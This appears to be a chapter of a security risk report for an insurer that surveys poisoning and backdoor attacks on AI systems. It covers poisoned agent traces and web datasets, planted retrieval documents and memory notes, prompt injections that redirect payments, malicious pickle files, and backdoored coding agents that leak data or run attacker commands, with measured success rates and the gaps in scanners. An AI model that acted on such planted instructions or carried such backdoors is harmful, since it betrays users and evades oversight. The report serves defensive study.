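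Companies that build agents often fine-tune them on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned traces so that an agent would send a user's private information to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared. In a simulated retail service with about 4,000 training samples, 40 poisoned samples had no effect, but the attack succeeded 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. On a web-browsing task with about 45,000 samples, 225 was the smallest number with any effect, and 454 gave a 99% success rate. The poisoned agents completed their normal tasks about as well as agents trained on clean traces, so a company would not detect the attack by monitoring task performance.

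The attacker doesn't need access to the dataset. Developers often collect traces by recording a capable "teacher" agent as it works through websites or tools, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues put prompt injections into that environment. When the teacher followed one, the recording of its mistake became a training example. Fine-tuning on the recordings raised the injections' success rate against the cheaper model from 17% to 100% on retail tasks and from 41% to 92% on web tasks. A prompt injection that would have affected one session had become a lasting weakness in a new model. The insurer could create the same weakness by training a small agent on last year's logs, if a claimant's email had misled the agent that produced them.

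Automated screening with four safety classifiers removed too little of the poisoned training data. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned traces, and the one with the highest detection rate also flagged half of the harmless retail samples, apparently because they contained addresses and card numbers. One classifier caught 69% of the web traces that contained visible injections, with no false alarms, but more than 370 poisoned samples would have remained, well above the 225 that had some effect in the earlier test.

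In the web task from these experiments, with 5% of the data poisoned, a meaningful phrase worked as a trigger 98% of the time, while a random-looking string of similar length worked only 8% of the time. Models seem to learn associations more readily when the trigger resembles ordinary text. This makes defense harder, because a strange string would be easier to search for.

### Getting poison into a web dataset

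The pretraining experiments all begin with the poison already in the data, so their success rates leave out the chance of getting it there.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show in detail how an outsider could poison a large training dataset. Many of the domains listed in popular image datasets had expired. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. The researchers bought some domains themselves and, over six months, recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate simulation, 1,000 altered images were enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

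Their second attack used Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots that developers train on. Moderators usually remove vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before a page is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, without accounting for bans and limits on editing. They also checked two of the datasets for signs of the domain attack and found none.

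Six of the datasets now include hashes of the images, and the most popular download tool can check them. However, checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three newer datasets appeared without hashes even after the researchers published their warning. The researchers also notified Wikipedia and suggested taking snapshots in random order or holding them back while moderators reviewed recent edits.

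Hashes cannot protect a general crawl of the web, because there is no trusted original to compare against. This matters more for language models, which get much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would get from there into a training set. They multiplied three measured rates:

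| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has public comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives extraction of the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the developer's filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 of them to get 250 comments into the data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. An attacker who chose only pages with comments would need far fewer. But the researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them, so they did not measure how many would be removed by spam filters and moderators. Their comments also averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them contain only a small fraction of the text in the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor. The two results therefore can't simply be combined into one attack.

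The same work gives the best evidence on data filtering. The filters removed most pages with comments, but they assessed whole pages, and planted comments were not removed significantly more often than natural ones. Poison could not get in through advertisements because the crawler doesn't save their text. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in normal prose. This common step might therefore stop the attack behind the best-known figure but let through something closer to the prose that worked best for Hu and colleagues. They inserted their documents into a dataset that had already been filtered, so nobody knows how many would have survived filtering.

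All these rates come from one openly documented set of filters. Commercial developers may do better or worse.

### Later training and larger models

Backdoors planted in pretraining still have to survive post-training. The evidence on this conflicts.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data and found that three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. These attacks made models produce gibberish, leak the prompt, or prefer one product or false fact over another. The fourth, meant to switch off safety restrictions, did not last. Souly and colleagues say they have not tested their backdoors against realistic post-training. In a simplified version of it, they trained the 6.9-billion-weight model to answer German questions in English, and the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to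 below 30%.

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments could make a model favour one brand over another. After instruction training, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect, while the largest, with 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the backdoor remained intact after post-training and was stronger in larger models.

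One possible explanation is that later training weakens a backdoor more when it directly counters the planted behaviour. Teaching a model to answer in English counters a backdoor that makes it answer in German. Clean command-line exercises never include the attacker's file path, so they don't counter what the model learned about that path. If this is right, general-purpose post-training offers little protection against a narrow backdoor, and security teams need some idea of what was planted to remove it deliberately. No one has yet compared the different kinds of poison under the same post-training.

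Model size is a more serious gap. The largest model pretrained on poisoned data in these studies had 13 billion weights, and the largest with a command-running backdoor had 4 billion. Leading models are far bigger and are trained on far more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about the 250-document result, adding that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data. In fine-tuning, where experiments are cheaper, Boisvert and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion weights and their attack still worked more than 99% of the time, so size alone is no defence there. For pretraining, the upward trend from 0.6 to 4 billion weights is a reason to worry about larger models, but it is based on three model sizes.

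A company that relies on a leading hosted model therefore has no measured success rate for its estimate and should use a wide range for the risk of poisoned pretraining data. The 92.7% figure is not a substitute, because it applies only when the poison is already in the dataset, the trigger appears, and the agent gets 32 chances to act on it.

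## Poisoned documents and memory in running systems

An attacker who can put a document where an AI system looks things up can change what the model reads just before it answers, without influencing its training or changing its weights. These attacks are much easier to test than poisoned pretraining, so researchers have measured them on commercial models released in 2026.

### How a planted document gets into an answer

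A retrieval system works in four steps:

1. Software splits the organisation's documents into passages and stores them. For each passage it computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers.
2. When someone asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question too.
3. It compares the question's embedding with the stored ones and selects the closest passages, often five or ten.
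4. It gives those passages and the question to a language model, which writes the answer.

A planted document therefore works only if the search selects it in the third step and it then sways the model in the fourth. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call these the retrieval and generation conditions. They took 100 questions from each of three public collections, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five planted passages per question to databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. Every planted passage combined a short false text with wording that made it match the question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. Writing a passage took about two requests to GPT-4 on average.

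The comparisons show why an attacker needs both conditions. On the first collection, the search almost always selected passages that just repeated the question, but these produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time. False texts without the matching wording made up about half of the selected passages and produced it 69% of the time.

However, the test favored the attacker. The system selected five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model often received only planted passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer. Later tests mostly use one planted document among genuine ones, which is closer to what an outsider could plant in a company folder.

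### One document against newer models

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, planted one passage per question and tested four system designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. For each of the 921 questions, the search normally found a correct source among its top ten passages. One version of the planted passage was an ordinary false statement in encyclopedia style, and the other was written to match the question and discredit the correct sources as outdated.

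The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the search selected the planted passage, counting only questions the system answered correctly without that passage.

| System design | Ordinary false passage | Crafted passage |
|---|---|---|
| One search, ten passages | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Ten agents that read one passage each and debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
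| Model that writes code to compare about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The single search selected the crafted passage nearly every time but the ordinary false passage only 61.5% of the time, so the ordinary passage had about a 30% chance (0.615 × 0.493) of producing a wrong answer. An outdated price list that nobody planted could do the same damage, so a company has reason to fix this weakness even if nobody attacks it.

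The more resistant designs have limits. Even without an attack, the debating agents failed to give a definite answer to 41% of the questions. The code-writing model may have done well only because one false passage was diluted among thousands of genuine ones. Repeated searching presumably helps only if other documents cover the same point, and a company may have only one document with a supplier's bank details.

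The choice of model also affects the risk. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) gave five models planted documents with harmful technical advice, such as how to switch off a login check. GPT-5.3 passed on the advice in 7 of 15 scenarios and Llama 4 in 14. With so few scenarios, only the large gap between models is informative. The attack needed the search to find two planted documents together, which happened in 38% of 50 separate trials. Adding ordinary keyword search reduced this to zero, but attackers who tuned their documents to both kinds of search succeeded 20% to 44% of the time.

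Some published success rates are too high because researchers count any answer that contains the false claim. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) found the false claim in 60 of 100 answers from a small Llama model, but only 35 endorsed it, according to a second model used as a judge. Some of the others mentioned the claim to question it. Korn's figures avoid most of this problem because they leave out answers that reached the correct conclusion. When Dahal and Xiong told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, endorsements rose from 35 to 61.

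### Agent memory

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next. Many agents therefore have a memory system that saves notes during or after a session and adds the relevant ones to later sessions. Memory poisoning plants a false note in that system. Microsoft (2026) describes companies doing this for marketing, with "Summarize with AI" buttons that carry hidden requests for the AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

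The attack has three stages. The system must save the note, select it later and then act on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage on six models, using 700 combinations of a document and a false memory about the user. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories meant to change its conversation and 91.5% of those meant to change its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively.

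The false note had much more effect on later requests about a related subject. In the agent tests, the memory system selected the note for 94% to 98% of related requests, and agents that received it acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. For unrelated requests, the system selected the note 13% to 18% of the time, and agents acted on it in at most 17% of those cases. Across all three stages, the attack succeeded on 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. The researchers also tried attacks that had worked in their tests on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of 25 planted the memory.

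*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how a single planted instruction affected an agent's later tasks. An agent using GPT-5.6-Luna worked through 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks with each of five memory systems. The researchers intervened only once per sequence, adding the instruction to one tool result in the first task. In 14.5% to 45.7% of sequences, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task. Tailoring the instruction to the memory system raised this to between 30.1% and 71.0%.

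In the first task, the agent followed the instruction at most about a quarter of the time, but four of the five systems saved some version of it in about 98% of runs. An agent that appears to have ignored an attack may therefore still have stored the instruction. However, one system saved the text almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, because its search returned short facts that often left the instruction out.

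Filling the memory with about 50 harmless earlier conversations weakened the attack in every system. The attack then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. It had no effect in one system, but in another it still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. Tests that start from an empty memory probably overstate the risk to an agent that has been in use for months.

Attackers may not need a document to poison an agent's memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an attack that got false records into memory 98.2% of the time through queries alone. That would be a serious problem for an agent that serves many customers from one shared memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were easier to exploit when they were designed to save and look up memories more readily, which is also what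 makes memory useful.

### False facts and hidden instructions

A planted text can contain a hidden instruction, which the model follows, or a false fact, which the model treats as evidence. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of each in a payment task. In the first, the user asks an agent to move a refund into savings, but a hidden command makes it pay a bill instead. In the second, the user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a dinner. The agent still performs that task, but a false "correction" to the total makes it send the wrong amount.

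Prompt injection relies on hidden instructions. A job applicant, for example, might put invisible text in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. Security staff often compare this with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

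The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection can be fixed the way SQL injection can. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains why. A database distinguishes commands from data, and a parameterised query enforces the separation. A language model has no such distinction and predicts the next token from a single sequence, whether the earlier tokens came from the developer or from a stranger's email. Developers can mark outside text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but these measures only change how likely the model is to follow instructions in that text. Blocking known phrases doesn't work well because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

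David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he thinks they can't fully fix a language model, so he advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to avoid language models where they can't accept the remaining risk. He says only that there is "a good chance" the problem will never have a proper fix. His argument rests on how current models process text, so it might not apply to a different design.

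A product that detects only injected instructions will miss false facts. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop them, because a retrieval system is supposed to use the facts in its documents. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, false facts also succeeded more often than injected instructions, at 97% versus 62% on one collection and 99% versus 93% on another.

### Comparison with training-data poisoning

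| | Training data | Retrieved documents | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the attacker | Hundreds of documents or more, many of which filters may remove | One document, if the attacker can write to a source | One document or message that the agent reads |
| Speed | After the next training run and release | Once the system has indexed the document | From the next session |
| Persistence | While the model is in use, unless later training weakens the effect | Until someone removes the document | Until someone removes the note and any copies |
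| Detection | No readable trace in the weights, and tests without the trigger miss a backdoor | Readable text, and a record of its use if the system logs retrieved passages | Readable text, but it may look like a normal preference |
| Reversal | Retrain or replace the model | Delete the document and update the index | Delete every affected note or restore an earlier copy |

For most attackers, the running system is an easier target than the training data. However, poisoned training data could affect every customer of a model, while a planted document affects one organisation and usually one subject.

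Planted documents can be hard to detect even though their text is readable. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector based on retrieval scores that caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage but none with five, presumably because no passage stood out once all of them were poisoned. They also tested planted passages that mislead only in combination with a genuine one, so a person reading the planted passage alone may see nothing wrong. Once someone suspects an answer, a better check is to remove the suspect passages and ask the question again, which requires a log of what the system retrieved.

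Memory is harder to clean because poison spreads within it. When an agent acts on a false note, it may save a record of what it did, and that record repeats the false information. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, 18% to 40% of the later tasks that retrieved poisoned notes retrieved at least one written after the original attack.

### A false bank account in a shared folder

Suppose the insurer pays a car repair firm $40,000 a month. Someone uses a contractor's stolen login to put a one-page notice in a shared folder. The notice gives a new bank account for the firm.

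In the first version of the example, the insurer's assistant only answers questions. An accounts clerk asks it which account to pay. The notice names the firm and concerns its bank details, so the search probably retrieves both the notice and the genuine record. The model then has to choose between them, and the notice looks more recent. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also writes its planted documents as apparent updates instead of commands, so they contain no hidden instructions for a filter to detect.

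The insurer loses money only if the clerk pays without phoning the firm to check. This example assumes a 60% chance that the search selects the notice, a 50% chance that the notice then sways the model, and a 20% chance that the clerk pays without checking. The first two figures are close to Korn's results for an ordinary false passage and a single search, and the third is invented.

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 6%

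6% × $40,000 = $2,400 expected loss per attempt

In the second version, an agent looks up the account and pays the invoice itself. Without the clerk, the chance of a loss rises to 30% and the expected loss to $12,000, though the document and the model are the same. If the agent searched for confirmation first and the notice swayed it 15% of the time, as in Korn's test, the expected loss would fall to $3,600. A carefully crafted notice would raise all these figures.

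Attackers can also use hidden instructions to redirect an agent's payments. *GreyZone* (2026), which tested working agent applications, put a note in an invoice to redirect a payment. In one run, the banking assistant chose the attacker's recipient, then asked the user to confirm because its developers had told it to do so before every payment. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity showed that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot change the recipient of a bank transfer. According to Futurism, the employee didn't have to open the email. Fortune (2024) noted that several of his other attacks first required access to someone's email account.

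Asking for confirmation helps only if the person compares the account with a source the attacker can't edit. *A2AS* (2025), which describes a similar invoice attack, warns that employees can't be relied on to verify every invoice when there are many. A second AI check may not be independent either. One test in *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) plants a note meant to make an invoice-fraud checker dismiss mismatched bank accounts as leftovers from a bank migration. If the insurer's checker reads the same shared folder, one attacker could mislead both systems.

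When the repair firm complains about a missing payment, the insurer will find and delete the notice. But if the agent has saved the new account number in its memory, next month's payment may still go to the attacker. Staff also need to search the memory for that number and hold payments to the firm until they have removed every copy.

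## Malicious code and altered weights in model files

A malicious model file can do harm on the computer that opens it or stay in use for years as part of a trusted assistant, whereas a planted document does harm only while a system can find it. The insurer downloads an open-weight model and takes an adapter from a contractor, and either file could contain malicious code or altered weights. A malware scan will sometimes detect the code, but it will not detect the altered weights.

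### Why opening a model file can run code

To save a model, a program turns objects in its memory into a file that another program can turn back into objects. Python, the language most AI developers use, has a built-in format for this called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and some of those instructions make Python look up a function by name and call it. Normally these functions recreate the model's weights, but a malicious file can name a function that runs operating-system commands.

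Python follows the instructions in a pickle file while loading it, so an attack can finish before anyone prompts the model. The code runs with the permissions of whoever opened the file, often an engineer who can reach training data and cloud accounts. Pickle's designers intended this behavior, so no patch will remove the danger. Python's documentation tells users to open only files they trust.

PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, saved weights as pickle files for years. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loading function accepts only a short list of harmless functions by default. Earlier versions offered the same restriction as an option, but the developers later disclosed a flaw that let a malicious file run code despite it. The restriction therefore protects only up-to-date installations, and an engineer can still switch it off when a file fails to load.

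### Other places for code in a model download

A model usually comes as a folder of files, and the weights are only one of them. Some models use a design that the standard libraries don't support, so the publisher includes Python code to run them. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs that code only if the user sets an option to trust it, and the model won't work without the code. Unless the user also pins the version, the publisher can change the code after a security team has reviewed it. Keras, another library, lets publishers put small pieces of Python inside the model itself, though recent versions block these by default.

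Chat templates are easier to overlook. A chat template is a short program that runs on every request and combines the operator's instructions and the user's messages into the text the model reads. If the software that runs the template doesn't confine it, a malicious template can execute commands on the computer. In 2024, researchers found this flaw in a popular tool for running models locally.

A confined template can still alter what the model reads. It could add a hidden instruction whenever a message mentions a particular company, which would create a backdoor without changing the model's weights. GGUF, a popular format for running models on laptops, stores the template in the same file as the weights, so many users never see it. However, the template is readable text, so a reviewer can compare it with the original publisher's version.

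### What weights-only formats stop

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, leaves out the instructions that make pickle dangerous. The file starts with a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The loading program copies them into memory and never calls a function named in the file, so an attacker can't use the file to run code unless the loading program has a bug.

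The safetensors format doesn't protect against custom code or a template in the same folder, or against what the model does once it is running. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a study of an agent model with data theft built into its weights, points out that safetensors and file scanners deal only with code that runs at load time. An engineer who converts a pickle file to safetensors also has to open the pickle file first, preferably on an isolated machine, and the conversion copies any backdoor in the weights.

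Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025) found in *PickleBall* that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Restrictive loading rules rejected 15% of those models, which gives engineers a reason to turn the rules off. An organisation that accepts only safetensors files will have to do without some models or convert them itself.

### What file scanners miss

Hugging Face and several security companies scan model files for malicious code. A scanner typically unpacks the file, lists the functions its instructions would call, and compares them with a list of dangerous ones. This works for crude attacks, but a scanner has to recognise every place where a library might look for pickled data and every function that could do harm.

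Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested both requirements in *The Art of Hide and Seek*. They found 22 ways in which five major AI libraries load pickled data, and existing scanners missed 19 entirely. They also collected 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner failed to flag 89% of them. The researchers reported their findings to the vendors, who may have since closed these gaps, so the current miss rate may be lower. The 89% also reflects attacks that experts designed to evade scanners, whereas an ordinary criminal may reuse code that every scanner detects.

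A list of permitted functions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it blocks unknown functions by default. Kellas and colleagues built a loader that works out which functions each library's harmless models need and permits only those. It rejected every malicious model in their collection but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones. A company that uses a handful of models can probably deal with the exceptions by hand, but a research department that tries a new model every day will find this much harder.

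### Backdoored coding agents

A file can pass all these checks and still hold a model that an attacker trained. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), describes two ways to turn a coding agent against its user. An attacker can use data poisoning, by tampering with a dataset that somebody else will use in post-training, or model injection, by publishing a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). Either can end with the agent running the attacker's code on the user's machine.

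*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the checkpoint attack works. Three of its researchers also worked on the Microsoft post. The team used two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They recorded a much larger model solving about 2,400 coding tasks, altered some of the recordings, and fine-tuned the small models on the full set. In the altered recordings, a trigger appears in something the agent reads, such as a file, and the agent responds with a malicious command. A short stage of reinforcement learning on clean tasks then restored some of the performance lost in fine-tuning.

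The backdoors were meant to delete the user's project, leak the commands the user types, or give the attacker remote access. To test them, the researchers put the trigger into five well-known open-source projects that the models had not trained on. The results depended heavily on the amount of poison.

| Altered recordings, relative to clean ones | Attack success in unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|
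| 10% or less (command leak only) | 0% |
| 25% | 32.7% to 63.4% |
| 50% | 84.1% to 94.8% |

The percentages in the left column overstate the poison's share of the training set, because the researchers also added one clean counterpart for each altered recording. At the highest rate the share was

1,200 altered ÷ (2,400 clean + 1,200 altered + 1,200 counterparts) = 25%

A quarter is still far more than the tiny fraction needed for the gibberish backdoor in pretraining. That would be a serious obstacle for someone who can slip only a few records into another company's dataset, but not for someone who publishes the model and chooses all its training data. Other attacks may not share the zero success rate seen here at low poisoning rates. Boisvert and colleagues got a 99% success rate with about 1% of their agent's training data poisoned, perhaps because they tested the agent in the same kind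 of environment that had produced the data.

The backdoors rarely activated by accident. Without the trigger, the malicious command never appeared in eleven of the twelve set-ups at the two higher poison rates, and it appeared in 5% of trials in the twelfth.

### Effects on normal coding performance

A buyer choosing between models will probably look at benchmark scores. The next table shows the average scores on two sets of coding tasks for models with the command-leaking backdoor, and the attack's success rate at each stage.

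| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before poisoning | 31.0% | 42.9% | n/a |
| 4B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, before poisoning | 40.9% | 54.3% | n/a |
| 9B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

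Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance. This is fair for the smaller model, which finished ahead of the original on one benchmark and two points behind on the other. The larger model remained seven points behind on SWE-bench Verified. The conclusion holds for it only if one excludes the tasks on which it ran out of time, and customers would notice those failures too. The smaller model's gain doesn't show that a backdoor improves a model, because the original might have gained as much from the same extra training.

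The reinforcement learning barely changed the attack's success rate, so a customer probably can't remove such a backdoor by training a downloaded model further on clean coding tasks. Hu and colleagues found a similar result for backdoors from pretraining.

In the altered recordings, the model's written reasoning included an acknowledgement of the trigger before the malicious command. When the researchers removed these acknowledgements, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. A company that logs an agent's reasoning as well as its final reply might therefore see the attack in those logs. The researchers suspect that larger models could learn the behaviour without the acknowledgement, so this method of detection may not keep working.

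The attack's success rate also depends on the coding tool. The researchers made the recordings in Claude Code, where the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. In Codex CLI, which gives models a different set of tools, the trigger worked 37% of the time with the smaller model and 63% with the larger. An attacker can also tie a backdoor to a single tool, so a model that behaves well in a test environment may behave differently in the one staff use.

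Some triggers activate without the attacker sending anything to the model. *SilentCall* (2026) made two training examples from each of about 9,000 generated coding conversations. In one, the system date falls before 2026 and the assistant does only what the user asked. In the other, the year is 2026 and the assistant also uploads data to an outside address. A company that tested a model trained on these pairs in 2025 would have seen nothing wrong. Repeating the tests with the computer's clock set forward would expose this trigger, but only if the testers thought to vary the date.

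### A model that leaks the documents it reads

A model that can't run commands may still handle confidential text. In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in the model that writes a retrieval system's answers. The attacker publishes the model, and a company connects it to its own documents. The attacker then asks the company's system a question containing the trigger, an emoji in these experiments. The search works as usual, but the model replies with a scrambled copy of the retrieved documents, which the attacker can unscramble.

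The researchers fine-tuned three models, each with about 3 billion weights, on 10,000 examples from each of three collections. By default, they poisoned 40% of the examples. They counted an attack as successful if the recovered text scored above 0.5 on a measure of overlap with the original text, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Documents | "Success" with clean models | Success with backdoored models |
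|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 0% to 1% | 91% to 100% |
| Company emails | 0% | 58% to 73% |
| Program code | 40% to 44% | 86% to 88% |

The clean models' scores on program code show that the measure can count a leak without an attack, because a normal answer to a coding question often repeats much of the retrieved code. The backdoor's effect on code is therefore better described as a rise of about 45 percentage points. The figures for medical conversations and emails don't have this problem, but even there, an attack counted as successful may recover a document with parts missing.

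On questions without the trigger, the backdoored models scored within 0.03 of the clean ones on quality measures that run from 0 to 1. Training them further on clean data lowered the attack's success rate on medical conversations by at most two points. On the other two collections, 54% to 86% of attacks still worked. Output filters did little. The one that looks for text copied from the documents had no effect because the scrambled copy doesn't resemble them, though it stopped every attack in which the model repeated the documents word for word.

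The attacker must be able to query the system. The insurer's assistant answers only staff, so an outsider would need a stolen login. If the insurer opened it to policyholders, any policyholder who knew the trigger could try the attack. But the model can leak only what the search gives it. If the system searched only files the user may already see, a policyholder would get only a scrambled copy of his own claim. Chen and colleagues did not test such access controls.

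### Editing a handful of neurons

The attacks above require a training run, but *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also edit an existing model directly. Large models contain many "dormant" neurons, small computing units that contribute almost nothing to normal output. The Microsoft researchers rewrote a few of these in the last layer so that they stay inactive until the trigger appears, then force the model to write a short command. This is enough for an attack because the command can download a longer program.

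The researchers changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in an 8-billion-weight model made for command-line work, using 23 recorded sessions to set the new values. The model then wrote the attacker's command in 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of those without it. The attack was less reliable on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeding 51.0% of the time with 23 sessions and 83.7% with about 2,400. The edited model's scores on mathematics and command-line benchmarks stayed close to the original's. In an agent format that the researchers had not used to set the values, the attack produced the exact command 40% of the time.

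The method suits an insider who can write to a company's model files but has no computing budget, or someone who republishes a popular model. People often download a compressed or merged copy instead of the original release. Even a legitimate copy of this kind has a different hash from the original, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. Zeng and colleagues suggest comparing the weights instead, because their edit changes a few weights by a lot, while compression and fine-tuning change many weights a little. This comparison probably wouldn't detect the Kerkoporta models, because their backdoors come from ordinary fine-tuning.

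Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique outside research.

### Searching weights for backdoors

Scanners can find some conditional behaviours hidden in a model's weights. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector for their own attack, and it flagged 91.4% of the edited models in the test without needing a clean copy for comparison. *Model-as-a-Trojan* argues that no scanner can find such behaviour because it looks like any other capability until the trigger appears, but that claim is too strong.

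It also flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. Suppose that a company screens 1,000 models and one of them contains such an edit:

Chance of flagging the edited model: 91.4%

Clean models flagged: 999 × 0.097 ≈ 97

Fewer than one flagged model in a hundred would be malicious. A false alarm is a minor problem if the company is checking two models before it buys one, but a site that hosts hundreds of thousands would need a further test. The detector also looks for traces of only one technique. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) takes a broader approach and describes three signs of a backdoor that can be found without knowing the trigger.

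### Theft of fine-tuning data

A malicious model can also be used to steal the data a customer trains it on, most simply through custom code. The insurer's claims letters pass through the model's code during fine-tuning, so code from a malicious publisher could copy them to an outside server. Fine-tuning on a machine without internet access prevents that, but the code could still hide the letters in the finished model.

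An attacker can also capture fine-tuning data by altering only the weights of a pretrained model. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites 2024 work by Feng and Tramèr on this attack. The attacker prepares certain weights so that training on an example leaves a recoverable copy of it in them. The file contains no code, and no data leaves the organisation during training. The attacker needs access to the finished model to recover the data, so the risk is greatest for organisations that publish their fine-tuned models or pass them to partners. The insurer keeps its model private, so this attack is less of a threat to it than malicious code.

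### Tampering through hardware

File checks don't cover the weights once the computer has copied them into memory. Someone who can change that memory can change the model while the file on disk still matches its hash.

Rowhammer is the best-known way to do this. A program reads the same rows of memory over and over until the electrical disturbance flips a bit in a neighbouring row. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) did this on an Nvidia A6000, a graphics processor that companies use to run AI models. A single flipped bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%, which is sabotage that users would notice. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors, also by flipping one bit in an image classifier. Their attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and hardly changed the model's normal accuracy.

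Both attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same hardware as the model, and planting a backdoor also requires knowing the weights. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, so a company that runs one on a processor shared with other cloud customers should ask whether error-correcting memory is on. This memory repairs single flipped bits as they occur, but it doesn't protect against a compromised processor or compromised built-in software, which could alter the weights without Rowhammer. Neither experiment tested a language model acting as an agent, so neither provides a success rate for estimating the risk to one.

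### What each check catches

The table assumes that the organisation downloads the model. With a hosted model, only the supplier can carry out most of these checks.

| Carrier | Check | What it catches | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Malware scan | Calls to functions the scanner knows are dangerous | Unfamiliar functions and loading methods |
| Pickle file | Loader that permits only listed functions | Calls to any other function | Bugs in the loader; staff who switch the restriction off |
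| Custom model code | Code review and a fixed version | Malicious code that the reviewer recognises | Well-hidden code; other packages that the code downloads |
| Chat template | Comparison with the original publisher's template | Added code or instructions | A template that was malicious from the start |
| Weights or adapter in safetensors | Hash check | Changes made after the publisher computed the hash | A backdoor that was already there |
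| Weights or adapter in safetensors | Benchmarks and test questions | Poor performance; bad behaviour that the tests happen to trigger | Backdoors with a trigger nobody tried |
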